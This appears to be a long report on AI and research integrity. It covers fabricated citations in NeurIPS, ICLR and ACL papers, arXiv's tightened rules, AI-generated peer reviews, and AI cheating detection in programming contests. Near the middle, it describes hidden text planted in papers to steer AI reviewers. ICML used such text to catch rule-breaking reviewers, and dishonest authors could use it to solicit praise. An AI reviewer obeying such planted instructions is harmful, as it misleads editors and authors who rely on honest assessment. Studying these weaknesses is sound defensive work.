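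A month later, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, which reported the company's scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS had accepted. It listed 100 fabricated references, each checked by a member of staff, in about 1% of the papers (the article gives counts of both 51 and 53). One paper contained 13 of them. Some were crude, such as one that credited a well-known system to "John Doe and Jane Smith", another with an author called "Firstname Lastname", and several with identifiers ending in a row of Xs.

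At least three reviewers had read each of these papers, and NeurIPS had told its reviewers to flag such errors. Their failure to catch them mostly reflects how reviewers spend their time. Looking up 50 references at two minutes each would take 100 minutes, which a reviewer could reasonably prefer to spend on the experiments. Reviewers who know the field should still have noticed the name John Doe in a citation.

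The NeurIPS board told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. Its statement announced no retractions, although Shmatko and colleagues say that NeurIPS policy treats fabricated references as grounds for rejecting or revoking a paper.

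The board's explanation fits some of the cases. The listed paper on the AutoSciDACT system cited a reference with the right first author but the wrong title and identifier. Its researchers said a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and supplied the real one. Another entry on the list points to a real paper, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a wrong one and names the wrong conference. Neither mistake gives much reason to doubt the experiments. Thirteen false references in one paper are much harder to explain as formatting errors, and they give readers good reason to wonder what else nobody checked.

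In the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research*, whose title mocks the board's reply, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let authors correct them. Treating every case alike would be a mistake. A correction seems enough for one garbled reference to a real work, but several references to nonexistent works justify at least a fresh review of the whole paper.

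The true number of affected papers is uncertain. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers contained at least two likely fabricated references, and reported similar figures for the security conference USENIX Security. That is roughly five times GPTZero's share, even though GPTZero counted papers with only one fabricated reference. GPTZero published only references that a person had confirmed, and said it had found hundreds, so its count is a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues used an automated checker that excludes ordinary errors such as a wrong year. Their figure may well be closer to the truth, but automated counts have been badly wrong before.

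### How a reference check works

A typical check has four steps:

1. The software extracts the references. It splits the bibliography into entries and picks out each title, list of authors, place of publication and identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
2. It looks up each identifier and searches for the title in databases of scholarly work. If a database doesn't respond, the software should record the reference as unchecked, not as missing.
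3. It compares the title and authors with the record it finds. A small difference in the title may be harmless, since preprints often change their titles before publication.
4. A person examines every entry that is missing or doesn't match, and decides whether the cited work exists.

Errors in extracting references from papers can invalidate a count of fabricated citations. In January 2026, a researcher reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to nothing. That November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew this result and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The original software had read the papers as PDFs. It often captured extra text after a DOI, which made valid DOIs look invented, and it extracted no references from 16 of the papers. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was a fabrication,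 and nine of the 13 real fabrications were in papers it had failed to read.

İlter's corrected audit also shows how fabricated references can pass automated checks. Nine of the 13 mixed real details with invented ones. One cited a real paper on a method called Self-Refine with the correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Software that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed it. The first automated pass classed eight of the 13 as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. A later comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine mixed references. İlter found the others by checking the entries one by one, with help from Claude.

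Most references that software flags turn out to be real. İlter sent 326 for manual review, and 13 (4%) were fabricated. The others included blog posts, theses, papers missing from the databases and entries damaged during extraction. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references (about 6%) were fabricated. A conference that rejected papers solely because software flagged their references would therefore punish many authors whose references were real.

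ICLR ran into the same problem when it checked its 2026 submissions. Its system flagged, for example, references whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at every affected paper. ICLR rejected all papers with confirmed fabrications without further review, but allowed authors to appeal.

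Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large software scan at about four cents per paper. At that rate, scanning all 19,525 ICLR submissions would cost less than $800. Checking the flagged references by hand takes far more effort, though it mostly requires patience rather than expertise.

### Evidence of carelessness

A fabricated reference is good evidence that an author didn't check the bibliography, but weaker evidence that AI wrote the paper. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that around half of the NeurIPS papers on its list were likely AI-generated or had a high amount of AI use. The other half may include papers whose authors wrote every sentence themselves and used a chatbot only to format the references.

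A bibliography without fabricated references is even weaker evidence that authors didn't use AI. If 77% of biomedical papers in 2025 were AI-assisted and one in 458 had a fabricated reference, then at most about one in 350 AI-assisted papers had one, and a reference check would have missed the rest. Authors can also run a checker before they submit, and GPTZero markets its own to them. That helps keep false references out of the literature, but it also removes evidence that might have led an editor to examine a bad paper more closely.

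The errors do seem to be concentrated in unusually careless papers. If the 13 fabrications İlter found had fallen at random across the 50 surveys, about 11 or 12 surveys would have contained at least one. Only four did, and two of them contained 11 of the 13. Those two also had many other faulty references. An editor who finds several fabrications therefore has good reason to check the rest of the paper closely, whether or not AI wrote it.

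### What conferences now do

ICLR announced in November 2025 that it would reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. It used detectors to choose which papers area chairs should examine, but promised to act only if someone found concrete evidence, such as false claims or fabricated references. Authors who hide heavy AI use but check the result carefully are therefore unlikely to face a penalty. This is a gap in the rule, but the alternative is to reject papers on a detector's score.

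ICLR rejected 779 submissions without full review in 2026, about 4% of the total, for various procedural and content violations. It says fabricated references partly explain why the number was so high, but it hasn't published how many submissions were rejected for them.

The ACL conference went further in 2026 and rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted. Reviewers had caught many non-existent references earlier but missed the ones in these papers. Software flagged them during the final pre-publication checks, and human experts confirmed that the cited works didn't exist. ACL said the rule applied "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", which sensibly avoids any argument about who made the mistake. The timing was hard on authors, who learned of the problem only after their papers had been accepted. ICLR's earlier check is fairer and saves reviewers from spending hours on papers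 that the conference will reject anyway.

By contrast, the organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, relied on a detector. They screened the submissions with Pangram, under an agreement that the company would keep no data, and ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives. They rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, and asked for evidence of "substantial human engagement" for another 123.

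Pangram rarely flags long human texts in independent tests, so few of the 178 papers are likely to be wholly human work. Authors who wrote a draft and then had AI rewrite its sentences face a greater risk, since even light AI editing can trigger a flag. Asking 123 authors for evidence was a good way to handle this uncertainty, and the organisers could have offered the other 178 the same chance before deciding.

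Some conferences are also trying to reduce the number of weak papers. The chairs of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, says that generative AI has made the problem worse and announces new measures against it. ICLR says it is preparing severe penalties for authors who submit several slightly different versions of one paper.

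### arXiv's rules

arXiv does not send papers to peer reviewers. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is genuine research and belongs in the right subject, and they now have far more to check. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. It has tightened its rules four times in a year.

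| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Computer-science surveys and position papers must first pass peer review elsewhere |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author; an academic email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors face a one-year ban if a paper clearly shows that they didn't check AI output |
| October 2026 | Nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three active submissions |

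arXiv announced the first change in *Attention Authors* (2025), and Gault (2026) describes the whole sequence. Surveys were an obvious place to start, because a chatbot can summarise published papers without doing any new research. But the rule also keeps out good surveys until a journal or conference has accepted them, which may take months in a field where surveys date quickly.

The May ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check the AI's output. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, gave as examples fabricated references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an offer to change a summary. arXiv reasons that if authors didn't check the output, readers "can't trust anything in the paper". That goes too far for a single misformatted reference, but it is reasonable for a paper that still contains a chatbot's instruction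 to fill in the real data.

Section leaders must confirm each penalty, and authors can appeal, according to ChatAI. After the year ends, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. Some will then be allowed to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until they have posted three such papers, according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026).

arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. This gives each of them a reason to read the bibliography, but it may also punish a statistician who analysed the data and never saw the final draft. arXiv makes exceptions for people whose names somebody added without their consent. In collaborations of thousands of scientists, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration itself.

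Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A simple calculation supports their warning. At four cents a paper, scanning every paper submitted in September 2026 would cost about $1,600. But if the average paper has 40 references and 3.5% of them need human review, as in İlter's audit, people would have to check more than 55,000 references a month. arXiv could reduce the work by examining only papers with several suspicious entries, which also most deserve a ban. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that new tools don't stay useful for long anyway, because AI changes and authors adapt to arXiv's measures.

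The October limit doesn't depend on detecting AI. Dietterich told Gault that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, which delays everyone else's papers by days or weeks. A cap limits those authors directly, but it doesn't stop someone from posting one worthless AI-generated paper a month, and co-authors could probably get round it by taking turns to submit.

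Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of new science on arXiv to how many hours volunteers have, when researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. Two papers a month is plenty for most people, but the objection will become more serious if AI keeps speeding up good research. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

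## When the reviewers use AI

A conference that rejects papers with fabricated references still relies on its reviewers to judge the research. If a reviewer submits a chatbot's review as their own, the organisers will count it as an expert's opinion even though no expert has formed one. A bad AI-generated paper does little harm if a competent person reviews it, but that protection disappears if the reviewer leaves the review to AI as well.

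### A fifth of ICLR's reviews

ICLR makes its reviews public, so outsiders can study them. In November 2025, after authors complained of AI-written reviews, the company behind the AI detector Pangram ran it on all the reviews of that year's submissions. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half involved AI in some way.

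The company used EditLens, a model that sorts texts into five categories, from fully human to fully AI-generated, with three degrees of AI editing in between. To measure the model's errors, the company also ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. EditLens classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited. These are the vendor's own figures, but the test was sensible because it used the same kind of text. It can't measure how often EditLens classes a person's review as fully AI-generated when AI has only reworded it thoroughly. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, so that error could affect people who had formed their own opinion of the paper.

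*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that distinguishes AI-generated reviews from human reviews polished with AI. It splits a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper. AI models tend to raise the same points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones, which remain when AI rewords the text. On reviews of known origin, the detector classed fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated.

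EditLens classed 24% of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully AI-generated, but the other detector, Sem-Detect, classed only 5% that way. Sem-Detect's figure may be too low, because in tests it caught only about 65% of AI reviews when both the model and the prompt were new to it. But even if it caught only 65% of the AI reviews here and never flagged a human one, the true share would be only about 8%. Much of the remaining gap probably consists of reviews that AI largely worded but that contain some human judgement, though nobody has established who wrote them.

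ICLR papers get about four reviews each. If 21% of reviews were AI-generated and these were distributed at random, about one paper in five would have had at least two of them, and about one in 500 would have had only AI-generated reviews. With a 5% share, about one paper in 70 would have had two or more. Almost every paper therefore probably had at least one human-written review, but many may have had fewer than the organisers believed.

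AI-generated reviews also had higher scores, averaging 4.4 against 4.1 for human ones, according to Plagiarism Today. Emi argues that reviewers must have let AI judge the papers, since using AI only to reword a review wouldn't change its score. That is plausible, but reviewers who don't bother to write their own reviews may also be more lenient than others.

ICLR responded that it would penalize reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or fabricated references, and might reject their own papers. As with papers, it used detectors only to help find suspect reviews and left the decisions to area chairs. It also invited authors to report bad reviews privately, with evidence. A bland AI review with no false statements would probably go unpunished, even if nobody had read the paper.

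### ICML's hidden instructions

ICML went further in 2026 by setting two policies for reviewers. One banned them from using AI, and the other let them use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Authors could require the ban for their own papers, but they then had to follow it as reviewers. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy. ICML's *LLM Policy* warned that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own submissions rejected.

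The organisers put hidden instructions in the papers they sent out, rather than relying on an AI detector. The instructions were for chatbots to include certain phrases in their reviews, and a human reader wouldn't see them. A person then checked every flagged review for innocent explanations. The organisers calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was about one in 10,000. This is much better evidence than a detector's score, because an unusual writing style can't get a review flagged.

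ICML removed 795 reviews that broke the ban, written by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who must review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected 497 papers belonging to them, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 violators had no such paper to reject. ICML deleted all the reviews of the 51 people who had used AI in more than half of theirs, and removed those people from the reviewer pool.

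Like arXiv's ban, the penalty applied to co-authors who had broken no rule. A student could lose a conference paper because a supervisor submitted a chatbot's review of someone else's work. Banning only the reviewer would be fairer.

The test also missed most violations. It caught 506 reviewers, less than 5% of those under the ban. In an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, even though the survey excluded those ICML had caught. Some of these uses were minor, such as polishing a sentence. The hidden instructions mainly caught people who copied a chatbot's answer into the form, who are also the most likely to have let the chatbot judge the paper for them.

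Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can easily get round the method. Some survey respondents called it "already obsolete" and argued that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others preferred a complete ban because they expected any permitted use to expand. Their concern was reasonable, since 36.5% of the reviewers who were allowed limited help admitted using AI in a way that even the looser policy prohibited. Many blamed their workload or said they didn't know what was allowed.

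### Two randomised trials

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the choice of policy affected ICML's decisions. They took 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Average scores were almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Where the rules allowed AI, reviews were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. Adjusting for length halved that advantage. A second comparison covered 940 papers, each read by reviewers randomly assigned to the two policies. Scores and rated review quality did not differ between the two groups.

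The trial tested a ban on AI that many reviewers broke, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of AI use itself. Pangram classed 48% of the reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35% for those allowed to use AI. If the policy affected scores only by changing who used AI, the difference in average score between the groups would be about 0.13 times the average effect of AI use on a review's score. The second comparison put that difference between −0.07 and +0.07 points (a 95% confidence interval), so the effect of AI use could still be as large as half a point in either direction. The survey answers suggest that the ban changed behaviour more than Pangram detected, which would narrow this range. ICML can reasonably conclude that its choice of policy hardly affected which papers were accepted, but not that AI had no influence on the reviewers who used it.

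An earlier trial, at ICLR 2025, gave AI a smaller role. Reviewers wrote their own reviews, and an AI system then sent some of them private suggestions. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for this feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

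Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on a model called Llama. After the AI pointed to results already in the paper, the reviewer asked about a newer version of Llama instead. Being selected for feedback made reviews about 14 words longer on average, and authors wrote 6% longer replies to them. Selection had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance rates.

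Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews revised after AI feedback with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the benefit for a typical review, because the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the AI's suggestions. Still, having AI comment on a review that is already written is a promising use, because the reviewer has to form an opinion first.

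### AI-generated reviews as an extra check

The AAAI conference openly added one AI-generated review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examined each paper in stages, ran code to check the mathematics, searched the web for related work and then criticised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

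Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses about individual reviews. On average, they rated the AI reviews better than the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially finding technical errors and raising new points. But they also thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues and contained more technical mistakes. In nearly half of their responses, committee members agreed that the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and in a similar share they agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. The most common criticism in the written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. People chose whether to respond, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

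Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on papers from the previous year's conference in which an AI had planted 783 errors, one at a time. The system's reviews identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. It caught 76% of the errors of correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance, which fits the survey comments. The *BMJ* reviewers had found only about a third of the major errors planted in their articles, but those errors were different, and in the AAAI test AI both planted the errors and marked the results. Kim and colleagues cite a machine-learning conference at which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

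The best evidence for AI reviewing is in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study compared human and Claude Opus 4.8 reviews of the same 124 papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard-run service that pays carefully chosen experts to comment on drafts. A model from another company judged most of the comparisons, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-generated. Both the model and the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). The AI reviews invented no sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

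This makes it hard to argue that AI reviews are simply worse. But the Harvard service asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it. An AI might be excellent at suggesting improvements and still too lenient when judging whether to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved the papers.

Text hidden in a paper can influence AI reviewers, a weakness that people mostly don't share. ICML used hidden text to catch its own reviewers using AI, but a dishonest author could use it to ask for praise. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted contradictions and found that they detected errors well but could still be manipulated.

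AI reviewers might also favour AI-written papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined over 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences for signs that AI-assisted reviews treat AI-assisted papers differently, and at first found what looked like a systematic effect. Such patterns are easy to misread. At ICLR, papers with more AI text got lower scores, and AI-generated reviews gave higher scores. If AI reviews give especially generous scores to weak papers, they will appear to favour AI-written papers even if the source of the writing has no effect on the scores.

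### Confidentiality and grant reviewers

Funders have another reason to restrict reviewers' use of AI, because a grant proposal describes ideas that the applicant hasn't yet carried out or published. In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health banned its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. It reasoned that nobody could guarantee where the tools would send the text or who might later see it. That December the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload any part of a proposal to an AI tool it hadn't approved.

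Breaches are hard to find because grant reviews are usually private. In mid-2023, applicants to the Australian Research Council complained that some assessments of their proposals read like ChatGPT output. One reportedly contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. If so, the assessor almost certainly copied text from ChatGPT, though it's unclear from the label alone how much of the proposal they had shared with it. The council warned assessors that entering proposals into such tools breached confidentiality.

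A funder could solve the confidentiality problem by running a model on its own computers. Conferences already distinguish between AI tools. NeurIPS bars reviewers from sharing submissions with "unsanctioned LLMs", and ICML's looser policy allowed only tools that don't train on what users enter. But a private model would not provide the expert judgement that applicants were promised, so funders would still need a rule on who decides the score.

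### The case for declared AI reviews

The main argument for allowing AI reviews is that there aren't enough good reviewers. ICML's submissions grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. Verma points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that much of the work falls on junior researchers, who are already overburdened and almost never paid for it. A labelled AI review costs very little and may catch errors that a tired person would miss. Editors also know that it isn't a human opinion, which they wouldn't know if a reviewer had submitted the AI review secretly.

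The economist Alex Imas, whose argument Emi summarises, sees two problems with letting AI reviews replace human ones. AI reviews take so little effort that they would soon crowd out human judgement, and checking whether one is good takes as much work as reviewing the paper. The first problem is serious if reviewers can meet their obligations with a chatbot, but much less so if organisers generate the AI review themselves, as AAAI did. Imas is only partly right about the second, because an editor can quickly check an AI's claim that an equation is wrong, but not whether the review has missed something important.

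AI reviews also tend to raise the same points as one another more often than human reviews do. A second or third AI review therefore probably adds much less than another human review would, just as a second detector adds little if it shares the first one's mistakes.

Many researchers object to AI reviewing on principle. One ICML reviewer told Kim and colleagues that peer review "is the responsibility of peers, and not machines", and others feared that authors would start writing for AI readers. Even so, 54% of respondents supported some kind of trial of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, while 30% opposed it.

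NeurIPS is testing a middle course in 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a chatbot freely or to use one with structured guidance. The chatbot is built into the reviewing website, so the organisers could compare reviewers' prompts with their reviews instead of relying on a detector or on what reviewers say they did.

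## Similarity checks and supervised rooms in programming contests

Organisers of an online programming contest usually see only the finished program, whereas the NeurIPS organisers can read what reviewers type into the built-in chatbot. Contest organisers have tried to identify cheats using matching code, suspicious timing and contestants' explanations. These checks catch many careless cheats, but a contestant who understands an AI's solution and rewrites it can pass nearly all of them.

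### What the tests establish

An online judge checks a program's answers on hidden tests and limits the program's running time and memory, so a slow method fails even if its answers are right. One problem in a Codeforces contest on 21 November 2026 gave contestants a string of up to 100,000 letters. They had to rotate it to every possible starting point, rearrange each rotation in the same way and find the two results with the longest shared beginning. A string of the maximum length produces almost 5 billion pairs, so a program that compares them one by one is far too slow.

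*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how scoring varies between contests. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, a program has to pass every hidden test to earn credit. Ties are broken by time, with 20 minutes added for each wrong attempt at a problem that the team later solves. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, a program that passes only some groups of tests can still earn part of the points.

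Passing a contest's tests is good evidence that a program works, though weaker than a checked proof because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. It isn't evidence of who wrote the program. The program's method doesn't reveal AI use either, since a hard problem may have only one or two efficient solutions. In 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, testers gave a string problem to three AI models separately, and all three found the same method.

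An AI can use the judge's verdicts to improve its programs. Ficek and colleagues built a system that writes up to 200 programs for a problem, submits ten that differ from one another and uses their scores to write better ones. On the 2025 IOI problems, their smaller model averaged 361 out of 600 after the first round and 468 after the fifth, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.

### AI against the best contestants

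In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals and beat every human team, according to The Decoder (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reports that within half an hour its Gemini model solved a problem that no university team solved.

The gap widened in 2026. That July, the Japanese contest site AtCoder added an exhibition match against an OpenAI system to its World Tour Finals, an invitational event for some of the world's best programmers. The system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Two of those problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the heuristic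 division, where its system had come second a year earlier, even though the organisers had picked a problem they thought would suit humans.

At the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues' larger system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best student scored 498.27, and 361.12 was enough for gold. The IOI did not supervise the run or count it in the rankings, but the researchers say they kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

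Someone cheating at home doesn't have a laboratory's special system, so tests of publicly available models matter more here. The testers in 网易 also tried a harder problem from the November contest. Only one of the 519 contestants had solved it, almost 110 minutes after the start. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in about 12 and a half minutes, and Gemini 4 Neon returned one in about 15 and a half. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no program because it first tried to run a test of its idea, and the testers had switched off its tools.

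Both programs gave correct answers on 10,000 small cases. The testers checked them on their own computers, so the programs could still have failed one of Codeforces's hidden tests. The human contestants also had seven problems to solve in two hours. Even so, a contestant of modest ability could have used either model to finish above nearly everyone else in the contest, which was not held in person.

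### What the rules allow

On 14 September 2024, Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, restricted the use of AI in rated contests. MikeMirzayanov (2024), in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*, wrote that contestants could use AI to translate a problem, complete syntax and produce routine code, such as the lines that read the input. They could not give an AI any part of a problem to get a solution, or ask it to fix a program that the judge had rejected. People can use AI freely when they practise.

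AtCoder has stricter rules, which it extended in October 2025 from its two easier series of algorithm contests to its most difficult one. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) bans all generative AI except for translating the problem with a prompt that AtCoder supplies. Contestants must switch off AI code completion and may not use AI to convert a program from one language to another. They don't automatically break the rules if an AI summary appears above their search results, but they can lose their accounts for deliberately using such summaries.

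AtCoder banned code completion because it couldn't clearly separate acceptable suggestions from unacceptable ones. A contestant may want only to finish a line of code and be shown the central idea of the solution. Codeforces's rule requires contestants to judge for themselves which suggestions are acceptable, and nobody can check from the submitted program whether they did.

In heuristic contests, contestants compete to find the best answer they can to a problem that no program could solve perfectly in time, such as finding the shortest route through thousands of places. AtCoder used to allow AI in these contests as long as nobody automated a long series of attempts. Then AI became good enough to win them. Sakana AI says its agent finished ahead of 804 people in one four-hour contest.

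AtCoder banned AI in principle from its short heuristic contests starting on 29 August 2026. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons: contestants' own reasoning was having less effect on the results, and people who paid for expensive AI plans had an advantage. AtCoder still allows some code completion, because programs in these contests are much longer and the approved tools don't work through the problem as a chatbot does.

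| Use of AI during a contest | Codeforces, 2024 | AtCoder algorithm contests, 2025 | AtCoder short heuristic contests, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the problem | Allowed | Allowed with a set prompt | Allowed with a set prompt |
| Code completion | Syntax and minor suggestions | Banned | Features of three approved products |
| Chatbot help with the solution or debugging | Banned | Banned | Banned |

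AtCoder at first planned to keep allowing ordinary chatbots in its long heuristic contests, according to its *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). It now plans one division for humans only and another for people using AI. It doesn't expect to keep tightening the rules forever, because fewer and fewer people write large programs without AI. It may eventually offer every contestant the same AI service with a fixed amount of credit.

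### Matching code

Codeforces relies on a similarity check that predates chatbots to enforce its AI rule. If two contestants submit matching code that wasn't on the internet before the contest, the site treats this as evidence of cheating. The rules forbid copying from another contestant or from a chatbot, so it doesn't matter which one happened.

Programs that look for copied code typically ignore spacing and comments and replace every variable name with the same symbol. The lines "total = total + price" and "s = s + x" then become identical, so renaming variables doesn't hide copying. The software looks for long stretches where two simplified programs match. Short programs are hard to judge, because hundreds of honest people may solve an easy problem with almost the same five lines.

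A similarity check can catch AI code only if at least two people submit the same code. Suppose *m* contestants ask a chatbot for a solution and each gets one of *k* equally likely versions. The chance that a given contestant's version matches at least one other is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*m* − 1</sup>. With 100 such contestants and 20 versions, that chance is over 99%. With 1,000 versions, it is only about 9%. Contestants can also make a match less likely by asking for an unusual version or rewriting the code themselves. A match is strong evidence of cheating, at least for long programs, but a program that matches nothing could still be AI-generated.

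### Sudden improvement and fast answers

Contestants often notice cheating from results that seem too good. In *So many cheaters*, Ruzgar (2026) complained about people who had solved only problems rated 800 and were suddenly solving ones rated above 2,000. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on the same scale, and a contestant has roughly an even chance of solving a problem with their own rating. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance of solving a problem rated *g* points higher is 1/(1 + 10<sup>*g*/400</sup>), or about one in 1,000 for a gap of 1,200 points.

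One surprising success is weak evidence of cheating because so many people take part. If 10,000 contestants with that rating attempted the problem, about ten would solve it honestly. The formula is also unreliable for such large gaps, and some people improve quickly between contests or happen to know the right technique. Hundreds of surprising successes on the same problem would be much harder to explain without cheating, though they wouldn't show which solvers had cheated.

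A careful cheat can avoid sudden jumps in performance by asking AI for help only with problems near their own level. A commenter on a post by Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round, explains that the methods that catch cheats in online chess don't transfer because a chess game has dozens of moves to compare with a computer's choices, while a program is a single text. If AI raises the chance of solving a problem near the contestant's level from 50% to 100%, each solution only doubles the odds that the contestant is cheating. If the probability of cheating starts at 1%, five solved problems in a row would raise it to about 24% and ten to about 91%. In practice it would rise more slowly, because the contestant's rating would also go up and make the later successes less surprising.

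The pattern was more obvious in Global Round 29, which Um_nik coordinated. More people solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000, apparently because AI could solve G. Honest contestants saw how many people had solved G, assumed it was easy and skipped F to attempt it. Cheating therefore hurt their own performance as well as pushing them down the rankings.

Codeforces later removed many of the suspect solutions. One commenter thought it had removed every correct answer to problem G from low-rated contestants. Someone who appears to have helped run the round replied, in a personal capacity, that the methods included "very questionable" ones and might have produced several false positives. A low-rated contestant who had solved the problem on their own would have had difficulty proving it.

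### Reports from contestants, and the number 124

Contestants do much of the searching, reading one another's programs after a round and reporting the suspicious ones. In *Enough Is Enough*, vn4k (2026) complains that this takes too much manual effort and proposes software that would examine every submission after a contest and flag some for human review, without banning anyone automatically. Everyone would at least get the same check, whereas contestants tend to look at the people who finished near them.

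Such reports can also produce misleading statistics. After the Good Bye 2025 round, ink65536 (2026) wrote in *Goodbye 2025* that Codeforces had removed 124 AI cheats from the top 3,000, or 4.13%. The contestant inferred this from their own rank, which had moved from 3,141 to 3,017 after Codeforces removed some results.

The change in rank suggests that 124 people above ink65536 lost their places. But it doesn't show why, and Codeforces also removes people for copying from one another. The percentage is also slightly off, because 124 of the 3,140 people who had finished above ink65536 is 3.9%. The share of contestants who used AI could be lower than that if many of those removed had cheated in other ways, or much higher if most AI users weren't caught.

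### Recording how contestants write

soullless, another Codeforces user, proposed asking contestants to run a program called Xeppelin, which logs changes to their files during a contest. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's solution would typically leave a long gap, then one large change, then a correct submission. Contestants who supplied a log would get a "Verified" label, and the others could still compete for ratings.

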